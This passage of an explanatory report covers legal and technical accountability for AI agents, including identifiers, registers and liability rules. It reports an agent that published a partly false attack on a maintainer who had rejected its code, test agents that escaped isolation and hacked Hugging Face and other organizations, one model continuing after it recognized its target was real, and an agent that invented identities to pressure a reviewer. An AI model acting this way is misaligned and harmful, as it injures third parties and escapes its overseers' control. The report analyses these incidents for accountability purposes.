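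The number of penalties doesn't settle the matter either. In the regime's first seven years, the only other prominent fine was £642,430, imposed in 2018 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. So few cases could mean that the threat works, that reasonable steps are easy to document, or that regulators find these cases hard to prove. Researchers could compare banks with insurers between March 2016 and December 2018, when the regime covered banks but not yet insurers. But banks had also just been through a crisis and a series of other reforms, so even a clear fall in misconduct would be difficult to credit to the regime alone.

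A fair evaluation would also include the good decisions that fear of blame prevents. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed the first genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because approving it so quickly would look bad if anything went wrong. A manager who would be personally responsible for an AI agent may likewise reject it even if it makes fewer mistakes than the employees it would replace.

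The government is trying to reduce the regime's administrative burden while keeping named managers. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to halve that burden, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer senior roles and by removing the annual certification of other staff from legislation, so that regulators could design something simpler. The FCA and the PRA consulted on a first set of changes, including more time to fill a post when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, and planned to issue final rules in mid-2026. The regime has also expanded, and since September 1, 2026, the FCA's conduct rules have covered serious bullying and harassment at financial firms other than banks.

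None of these changes determines how much a senior manager must understand about an AI system to have taken reasonable steps. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on that by the end of the year.

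## Can each online agent be tied to one human?

A British bank has to give the regulator a senior manager's name before that person starts work, so the regulator already has the name if something fails. By contrast, when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a programmer on February 11, 2026, only its operator knew whose agent it was.

The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free chart-drawing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed a code change the agent had submitted because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then searched the internet for information about him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Some of its details were false.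 The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with whichever AI models they choose, so no single company could shut it down.

Other programmers helped Shambaugh study the agent, but they couldn't find its owner. Its public record on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, showed that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh invited the owner to write to him, anonymously if they wished. He proposed that they send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing who they were.

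The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether AI could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted on its own, 20 percent that the operator directed it, and 5 percent that a human wrote the post while pretending to be an AI. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account soon became inactive.

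The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the operator as unknown. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. He lost more privacy than the operator did, and the Casualty Actuarial Society writes that he told his story "at tremendous cost to his privacy". About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent. The news site Ars Technica then published AI-invented quotations attributed to him and had to retract the article.

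GitHub's terms of service already let a person set up an account for a machine only if that person provided a valid email address and took responsibility for what the account did. The rule did not help Shambaugh, because an email address need not reveal a name and GitHub doesn't publish it. A lawsuit might have revealed more, since GitHub probably had connection records and the companies that supplied the models may have had payment details. Shambaugh calls the agent untraceable, which was true for a volunteer with no power to demand these records.

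In August 2026 a US appeals court held that, under federal hacking law, it is a person, not an AI agent, who gains access to a computer. Mike Masnick points out on the technology blog Techdirt that it can be hard to work out who that person is.

### Eighty-eight agents for each owner

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million of them. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 human owners were behind all those agents:

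1,500,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 88 agents per owner

By the following Thursday, the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, according to Fortune (2026). Neither number measures how many AI agents were actually operating. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so a person could create any number of agents with a few lines of code. It also did not check whether an "agent" was an AI. Wiz concluded that the network largely consisted of humans operating fleets of bots.

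The site kept a record of owners, including email addresses and social media names, so in principle it partly met the demand for a responsible human behind each agent. But the database also exposed the agents' 1.5 million access keys, and anyone with a key could post as that agent. If a post had defamed someone, the record could have led to an owner whose agent never wrote it. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of Wiz's first report, although it took several rounds of fixes to close every gap.

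An owner who is easy to find may still have had little to do with what the agent did. In the earlier example, the supervisor of 40 agents had 1.5 seconds for each action. An owner of 88 equally busy agents would have about 0.7 seconds.

### What a car has and an agent lacks

Police can stop a car, read its plate and look up its keeper. An aircraft carries its registration on the outside, and a ship eventually has to enter a port, where the authorities can hold it until somebody pays. None of this requires the owner's cooperation. An online agent has no physical body to stop, and it reaches a website as a series of requests that can look much like those from a person's browser. It may also be running on a rented server in another country.

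Most agents don't identify themselves in a way that a website can check. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that 97.7 percent of the agent sessions that Arkose Labs classified as legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in presenting this as a problem. Even so, the figure suggests that blocking every unidentified agent would turn away a lot of honest customers.

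Software also raises difficulties that vehicles don't. An operator can start a second copy of an agent in seconds, with the same name and password. Many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, some of which exist for only a few seconds. Lawyers and engineers don't agree on what counts as one agent.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, and more than 1,200 used a message board to coordinate it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's account of an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. An identifier that Hugging Face could check might have led it to OpenAI sooner, but naming a separate human for each of the 700 agents would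 have added nothing, because one company ran them all.

Some agents act for several people at once. A couple might share one that books their holidays. An airline's agent may follow instructions from the company that developed it, the airline and a passenger, and these can conflict. A court can establish who was driving an ordinary car, but there may be no one person who gave an agent all its instructions.

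Openly released models make it harder to trace an agent through the company that built its model. Anyone can download such a model, change it and run it without the developer's knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Developers can hide an identifying pattern in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. That may reveal which model somebody used, but not who used it.

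An agent can also outlast its owner. The founder's agent that starts moving money after her death is an invented case, but companies will often face a more ordinary version, in which an employee resigns and leaves behind an agent that nobody else knows about. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data center. If so, even the server bill might not be enough to trace an agent to a person.

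### Ways to connect an agent to a person

The simplest tool is an agent identifier, a label that a website can check with a digital signature. The company that provides the agent signs the agent's requests with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the website uses to confirm that the signature is genuine.

An agent's label may identify a piece of software or one running instance of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that engineers have often failed to distinguish the two. Knowing the software is like knowing that a hit-and-run car was a Toyota. An identifier for each instance is closer to a license plate, but it only helps if someone records who was running that instance.

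A delegated credential proves what an agent is allowed to do. The user has a website issue the agent a token instead of giving the agent a password. The token is a string of data that grants limited access for a limited time. A calendar agent's token might let it read appointments until midnight but not delete them. Flanagan points out that a website can confirm this authority without knowing who granted it.

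Blycha and colleagues object that current technical protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether the person who authorized it had the right to do so. Suppose an intern connects an agent to the company's bank account. The token would be genuine, and the bank's computers would accept it, even if the company had never let interns spend money. The bank could trace the token to the intern's login, but the intern might be the wrong person to hold responsible.

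The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, applies the same idea to purchases through signed mandates. If the user is present, they sign the exact contents of the cart. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign its instructions in advance, including limits such as a maximum price. The signature makes it harder for the user to deny having given the instructions, and for the agent's provider to claim that they were broader.

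Inside a company, a directory can link each agent to an employee. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hurried purchasing team lets its new agent use an existing login with broad powers. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders without competitive bidding, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have to reconstruct events from fragments of chats and logs. Bradshaw would give each agent a named sponsor, its own permissions and a declared level of autonomy.

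Software companies have begun to sell tools that tie each agent to a human. Microsoft asks customers to name a sponsor for each agent in its directory, Entra Agent ID, and the sponsor decides whether the agent should keep running. The Agile Brand Guide's *HYPR Launches AgentPass to Assign Every AI Agent to an Accountable Human* (2026) announces a similar product from a security company. When a sponsor leaves, Microsoft's system can pass the role to the sponsor's manager. This prevents agents from being left without a sponsor, but the manager could be accountable in name only, because they may never have heard of the agent. A safer rule would pause the agent until the manager agrees to take it on. These directories also do little for people outside the company, who normally can't see them.

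A government register could be open to strangers. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes the federal register proposed in his bill. The Federal Trade Commission would evaluate each provider's agents, and only registered agents could act for users on large online platforms. An agent would need the user's specific consent to pass its authority to another agent, including a sub-agent. It would also have to record its actions in real time and give the user those records.

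Under the bill's record-keeping rule, an agent need not hand over records that its user has told it to delete. This protects users' privacy from the agent's provider, but it would also let a user who sent an agent to harass someone order it to destroy the evidence. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the list of providers as a way to establish human ownership of agents. The official summary doesn't go that far. It describes a register of providers, and users' names would presumably stay in the providers' files. The bill went to a Senate committee after its introduction.

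The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database in which companies list each high-risk AI system, rather than each running copy. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal register that ties every agent to one or more identified legal persons and checks its authority while it acts. SPRITE+ Hub's *Agent for Good*, a British research project, is developing a "Digital Agent Passport" that records an agent's identity, its permissions and who granted them.

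### One pair of running shoes

Suppose Nora tells an agent on her phone to buy running shoes by Friday for no more than $120. The agent sends a sub-agent to compare prices, picks a $115 pair and pays with her card while she sleeps. If everyone involved uses the tools described above, the purchase leaves six records.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's signed instructions | Someone with access to the key on her phone approved running shoes for up to $120 by Friday | Whether Nora was holding the phone |
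| The agent's identifier | The request came from software that the provider had signed for | Which copy sent it, if all copies share one identifier |
| The delegated credential | The agent could place this order through Nora's account | Whether it chose what she wanted |
| The shop's signed cart | The shop offered this pair at $115 | Whether the description was accurate |
| The payment record | The bank charged Nora's card and knew that an agent was involved | Who should bear the loss if the shoes are wrong |
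| The provider's registration | A particular company supplied the agent and has an address | Who Nora is |

If the agent had paid $180, the shop's price would not have matched Nora's instructions, and either the shop or the bank could have refused the sale. If the shoes are the wrong size, the records are less helpful because she never specified a size. The sub-agent may have caused the mistake, for example by copying the size from an old order for her son. An existing internet standard for exchanging credentials lets each credential record who is acting for whom, but the sub-agent will appear only if its credential was set up that way and every later service keeps that information.

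Nora's name comes mainly from her bank, which had to check her identity before opening her account. The shop needs only an address for the parcel. Finding the human behind this purchase was never very difficult, and the new records mostly help establish what she authorized.

MJ Rathbun's operator left fewer records that a stranger could find. The agent could publish its attack without paying Shambaugh or asking him to accept a credential. Tools designed for shopping therefore help most where people already have an address and a payment record, and least with free actions such as publishing an insult.

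### What standards bodies have done since November 2025

The *International AI Safety Report* assesses AI risks and is written by an international group of researchers, advised by representatives of 30 countries. In its November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues considered verifiable digital identities for agents, identifiers for individual instances, and systems that record what a user has permitted. They judged these tools to be at an early stage and thought it too soon to know whether the tools would work at scale. They expected the main difficulties to be cost, fitting the tools into existing systems, and tampering.

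In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on a paper about how organizations should identify and authorize them. If Warner's bill passes, NIST would also have to find or develop open protocols for verifying an agent's identity and registration, and for letting users withdraw their consent.

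The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan reports on a joint session of two IETF groups, one responsible for delegated credentials and the other for identifying software across systems. They were still working out whether an identifier should refer to the software or to one instance of it. Another session, on how to trace delegation between agents, was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF typically uses to check whether there is enough interest to form a working group.

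So the November 2025 judgment probably still holds. Engineers know how to sign a request and limit a credential, and companies already sell products that do both. But they have not settled how much a website needs to know about the chain of agents behind a request, and Flanagan suspects that deciding this will be at least as hard as building the tools.

### Directors of a thousand companies

Better tools would still leave the risk that the name on the record belongs to someone with no real connection to the agent. Company registers have had this problem for decades. A nominee director lends a company their name while somebody else makes the decisions. In 1998 an official British review by Andrew Edwards found that the 575 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships between them:

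15,000 ÷ 575 ≈ 26 directorships per resident

Three residents appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 directorships each. In 2012, journalists in Britain and abroad identified 28 nominee directors who had acted for more than 21,500 companies, or about 770 each. Moltbook's ratio of 88 agents per owner is modest by comparison.

Since October 2008, every British company has needed at least one director who is a natural person. This comes close to requiring a designated responsible human, but it didn't stop the nominees, who were all natural persons. Since November 2025, new directors have also had to prove their identity to the company register. That should catch invented names and stolen identities, but not a real person who signs whatever the owner sends, even though that person has the same legal duties as any other director.

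Shipping has a similar problem with flags of convenience, which let an owner register a ship in a country they have little connection to. According to the UN's trade agency, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register roughly 45 percent of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. Foreign registration is legal, and these registers do inspect ships. But an owner can hold each ship through a separate company in another country, so that an injured person finds a registered owner but no one with the money to compensate them.

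Even when a port holds a ship, the owner may not come forward, and crew with little power over the ship may be stuck on board. In November 2013 the *Rhosus*, a cargo ship under the Moldovan flag, arrived in Beirut carrying 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. The port would not let it leave, and the businessman who had been running it abandoned it. The captain and three of his crew had to stay on board until the following year. The cargo went into a warehouse, where it exploded in August 2020 and killed more than 200 people. Reporters then found documents that pointed to a different man as the real owner, through a company in Panama.

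People can also rent out their online accounts. Some approved couriers for British food delivery apps let others work under their names for a weekly fee. When the Home Office made random checks in April 2023, two in five of the delivery riders it stopped were working illegally. Some of them may not have been renting accounts, but renting gave people without the right to work an easy way around the apps' checks.

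A Maryland man named Minh Vong did the same with office jobs. He let a developer in China do remote programming work in his name, and at least 13 American companies paid more than $970,000 for it. One company's chief executive had checked Vong's identity on a video call and photographed him holding his passport and driver's license. The documents were real and the check correctly identified Vong, but it did not show who would do the work. A court sentenced him to 15 months in prison in December 2025.

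A register of AI agents could attract the same kind of business. If companies need a human name for each agent, someone will probably offer names for a fee, and a person with few assets may have little to lose by lending theirs. Limiting the number of agents per name would make this more expensive, but it would also penalize an honest engineer who runs a thousand simple agents well.

Testing control would be more useful than counting names. Shambaugh's key test showed only control, and Vong's passport showed only a name. A registrar could check both by verifying a person's identity and then, at a random time, telling them to pause the agent within an hour. A nominee could pass by phoning the real operator, so passing wouldn't prove that the named person runs the agent. But it would show that they could at least reach someone able to stop it, which Shambaugh couldn't do for six days.

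### The cost of naming everyone

Most people who use agents will never harm anyone, and a public name on every agent would expose them too. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request reveals much more than a record of visits to airline websites would. If the agent carried the same identifier everywhere, the airline, the clinic and the recruiter could combine what they knew, even if none of them had the person's name at first. Bengio and colleagues raise a related concern that tools for tracking AI models could let someone monitor legitimate research or private use.

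From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted comments. According to the communications regulator, the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9 to 13.0 percent in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from two popular sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement. Identification might have a larger effect on agents, because people may take more care with an agent that can cause expensive damage than with a rude comment. But a register of everyone's agents would also be an attractive target for hackers.

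A sealed identity could avoid much of this. The operator would prove their identity to a registrar, which would issue the agent an identifier that revealed nothing about the operator. Using a different identifier on each website would prevent the sites from linking their records of the agent. If the agent harmed someone, the victim could take the identifier to a court, which could order the registrar to disclose the operator's name. The license-plate scheme that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu favor works broadly like this.

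The registrar has to keep the names private until they are unsealed. Moltbook kept its users' email addresses private, but one wrong setting let the security firm Wiz read 35,000 of them. The registrar could split the key that unlocks the names between two organizations, so that a thief or a corrupt official would need both parts. That would protect against leaks, but not against a government that can order both organizations to hand over their parts. A dissident who runs an agent would be safer with no name on file.

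People might also use weak complaints to expose their critics. Some American courts already deal with this when a company sues an anonymous person over an online post. Under *Dendrite v. Doe*, a New Jersey decision from 2001, the company must try to notify the anonymous person and produce evidence for its claim before the court will reveal their identity. The same procedure would suit a sealed register. It would be slower than publishing every name, but an operator whose agent had merely annoyed a powerful company could object before losing their anonymity.

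Sealing seems the better default for private users, while a company that runs agents for customers has a weaker claim to secrecy and can put its name on them. Neither arrangement does much about operators who never register. GitHub could refuse agents without an identifier, and that might have stopped MJ Rathbun, which openly presented itself as an AI. But the operator's next agent could pose as a human programmer. To prevent that, GitHub would have to ask its human users to prove who they are too, which would recreate the problem South Korea had with online comments.

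## Whom does the law already hold responsible for an AI agent's acts?

If Shambaugh had learned who ran MJ Rathbun, he would still have needed a legal rule making that person responsible for what the agent published. Such rules exist for much of what agents do, although legislatures and courts made most of them with simpler machines in mind. They usually make the software's user or developer responsible, which often means a company, and they seldom require anyone to name a human in advance. They work best for contracts, because businesses have let machines place orders for decades, and worst when an agent harms someone who never dealt with its user or developer.

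### Who has to honor a machine's promise

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every US state except New York, covers contracts made by an "electronic agent", a program that acts or replies to messages without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The drafters' official comments treat the program as a tool, so the person who uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters also thought that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

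In the older legal sense, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else. An electronic agent is not a person, and this affects who bears the loss when it exceeds its authority. A company can usually refuse a deal if the employee who made it neither had nor appeared to have the authority. The seller can then sue the employee for implying that they had it. A seller can't sue a program, so if users could refuse any deal they hadn't authorized their software to make, sellers would bear the loss. It therefore makes sense, as a starting point, to hold the user to the deal.

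The same approach underlies UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national legislation from the UN's trade law commission. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the commission adopted it in July 2024 to support automated international contracts, including those that use AI. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't, UNCITRAL attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that.

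Suppose a hotel tells its purchasing agent to order 400 pillows and the agent orders 4,000. Under Article 7, the order is the hotel's. Article 8 releases the hotel if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect it. A supplier that had sold the same hotel 400 pillows every year would probably have to take back most of the 4,000, while a new supplier with no reason for suspicion could insist on payment. This division of risk seems fair because it gives each side a reason to watch for obvious mistakes.

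The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* predicts that enactment will take time, and the institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms that companies can put in their contracts in the meantime.

Without such a rule, a court may have to work out what a program's owner believed. In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a customer's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake and the seller must have known it. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the case depended on what the program's human programmer knew. He had not written it to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. That test would be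 hard to apply to an AI agent that develops its own way of bargaining, because no programmer decided in advance what it would offer.

Two disputes over chatbots show how differently courts can treat a machine's statements. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered Air Canada in February 2024 to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligently giving false information. Moffatt did not have to find out who had written or checked the chatbot's answers.

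A Chinese user, by contrast, lost his case against an AI company whose chatbot had given him false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. In a decision that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot make a promise of its own and that this one did not express the company's intention either. It also found that the company had taken reasonable care. The two decisions can be reconciled because a traveler can reasonably expect an airline's chatbot to know the airline's fares, but hardly anyone would expect an AI company to promise to pay 100,000 yuan if an answer about a university was wrong.

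### When no employee made a mistake

A victim of an accident usually has no contract with whoever caused it. If a careless courier runs over a pedestrian, the courier's employer has to pay even if its managers did everything right. This is called vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, and it helps victims because employers tend to have more money than couriers. But the employer is vicariously liable only if the courier did something wrong. If software makes the delivery, there may be no careless employee, and the software can't be negligent because it has no legal duties to breach.

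One response is to treat the software like an employee, so that the company pays if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has argued by analogy for extending *respondeat superior*, the rule of employer liability, to AI. The comparison works for an agent that does a recognizable human job, such as issuing refunds, but it's less clear what standard a court should apply to an agent that does something no employee could.

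Otherwise the victim has to show that a company or user was itself careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports an Australian case in which a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer could sue the man, but would have to show that the man should have expected this from an ordinary request. The customer could also sue the agent's developer, but would have to prove that its testing or safeguards were inadequate.

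Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. But courts measure carelessness against normal practice, which AI companies have not yet established.

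Lior replies that victims don't always need to see inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer from that alone that someone was at fault. The inference is persuasive there because a carefully driven car rarely runs a red light. It is weaker for the fitness class, since few judges would know how often a carefully tested agent does such a thing.

### California bars one excuse

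California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316 and in effect since January 1, 2026, bars one defense in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

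AB 316 is probably less powerful than that. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that they could have foreseen it, and according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also present evidence that others were at fault. In a Californian version of the fitness-class case, the developer could not argue that the agent did it by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted that the agent would hack a gym. A jury might find it hard to tell these arguments apart. The law at least stops a company from using the agent's independence as a complete defense, as the tribunal thought Air Canada was trying to do. The victim must still prove that somebody was negligent or that the product was defective.

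The statute also does little to sort out responsibility among several companies. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a coordinating agent that hands part of a job to a second company's agent, which calls on a third's. No human chose that combination. If their interaction causes harm, each developer can plausibly say that its own agent worked as intended. Vicarious liability doesn't help, because nobody authorized the whole chain. Product liability has rules for a manufacturer that assembles other companies' parts, but they assume it picked the parts beforehand.

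Srinivasan thinks AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defense, but its wording seems broad enough to cover all of them. Evidence is the greater problem, as she recognizes, because agents often leave no usable record of what they passed to one another. She would require a log at every handoff and an identity for each agent that can be traced to its developer. She also suggests that courts could presume the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would help victims most, because they could sue one company and leave it to recover money from the others. It might also discourage developers from letting their agents work with agents from developers they don't know, which may be reasonable until the logs exist.

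### Europe's new liability for defective software

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. They have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the developer's authorized representative. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

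The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant can instead show that it is likely. The court can then presume it, and the developer can rebut the presumption. When judging whether the product was defective, the court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

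Only human beings can claim, however, and only for certain kinds of harm: death, injury (including recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. If Alice's shop were in Paris and its agent wrongly charged Bob's card, the directive would not cover his $5,000 because that loss is purely financial. It also would not compensate a company whose servers an agent broke into. The directive excludes free open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

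In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue someone who used AI carelessly, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. Until the EU adopts one, a European victim whose loss falls outside the Product Liability Directive has to rely on national law, which varies a good deal between countries.

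### Rules that put a human in charge

Some regulations require a company to choose a person. Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Whoever deploys one must assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. The requirement that they have authority addresses da Luz's worry about shipping, where a master answers for a ship without the means to control it.

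Even so, the overseer is not quite a designated responsible human. The company doesn't have to publish the overseer's name, and Article 26(2) gives a rejected applicant no right to compensation from that person. The company pays any fine for breaking the rule, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Most everyday agents, including one that handles refunds, would not count as high-risk. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties from August of that year to December 2, 2027, for uses like hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

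In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan says was the first from any government to deal specifically with agents. One of its four parts is about making humans "meaningfully accountable". It advises companies to divide responsibilities clearly among managers, engineers, suppliers and users, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and to check that the people who approve them are not just clicking through. This is sensible advice, given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. But the framework is voluntary and gives victims no new legal claim.

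China mostly holds the company that provides the service responsible. Its 2023 rules on generative AI make the provider responsible for personal data and, as the producer, for content. The rules focus on what AI systems generate for the public, so they fit an agent that writes abusive text better than one that moves money. A separate law comes closer to requiring a named human. A company that handles the personal data of more than a million people must appoint someone to oversee its protection and report that person's name to the authorities. The appointed person answers for the company's handling of data, however many agents it runs, much as a British senior manager answers for a part of a bank. People directly responsible for serious violations can face fines of up to 1 million yuan.

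### Developers' own agents break into other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse such tasks for the test, and no customer or criminal was involved in the attack. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented". It shut down an internal research model that had taken part and brought in outside reviewers, with a committee of its board overseeing the work.

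OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment. One model continued after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer one stopped.

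The next week, Meta announced that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a mistake by the same contractor. That week, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that one of the agents it was testing had invented online identities to pressure a person into approving harmful code, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The institute declared a security incident.

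In each case an organization answered, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's statement names the person who approved the tests. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is more generous than blaming the contractor, but it is not an offer to accept legal liability. Victims might struggle to hold the developer liable, because a company is not normally liable for the negligence of an independent contractor it hires. There are exceptions for especially dangerous work, and a victim could also argue that the developer had supervised the contractor poorly. Britain's banking regulator took a similar view when it fined TSB's chief information officer for relying on a supplier's assurances.

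The victims would have struggled to bring a case without the developers' help. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack, but according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, it could not tell which model was behind them until OpenAI confirmed it. At least two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. Anthropic itself found the six runs only because it searched for them. If it had read a random 5 percent of its test runs, it would have had about one chance in four of coming across any of them:

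1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

Accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but the law professor Peter Salib said on the Lawfare podcast that OpenAI did not know what was happening until Hugging Face came to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that there were grounds for concern well before either the internal discovery or Hugging Face's contact. If so, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, which is one of the main defenses AB 316 leaves open.

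Europe's new rules would not have helped much. The Product Liability Directive covers products a company has put on the market or into service, and OpenAI never meant to release its research model. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Both laws are designed for dangers that begin when customers get the product, but these models harmed outsiders while their developers were still testing them.

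### Is it a crime if nobody meant it?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. No court has decided how the Act applies when a company's AI breaks in and no human wanted it to. An appeals court ruled on August 5, 2026, that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act over Perplexity's shopping agents. However, Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that those agents were acting for human users.

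In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, see a possible route to a conviction under the part of the Act that covers people who recklessly cause damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to turn off a highly capable model's safeguards and leave it with any connection to the outside world. The lawyers cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988. A court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though the program did damage without further direction from him.

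The comparison has a weakness, because that part of the Act requires the access to be intentional and allows only the damage to be reckless. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built a test environment to keep its models in. A victim can recover damages under the Act only if there was a violation, so a civil suit would face the same difficulty, and ordinary negligence looks like the more promising claim.

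British law may have a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offense to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm online. Parliament passed Britain's hacking law in 1990, long before this question arose.

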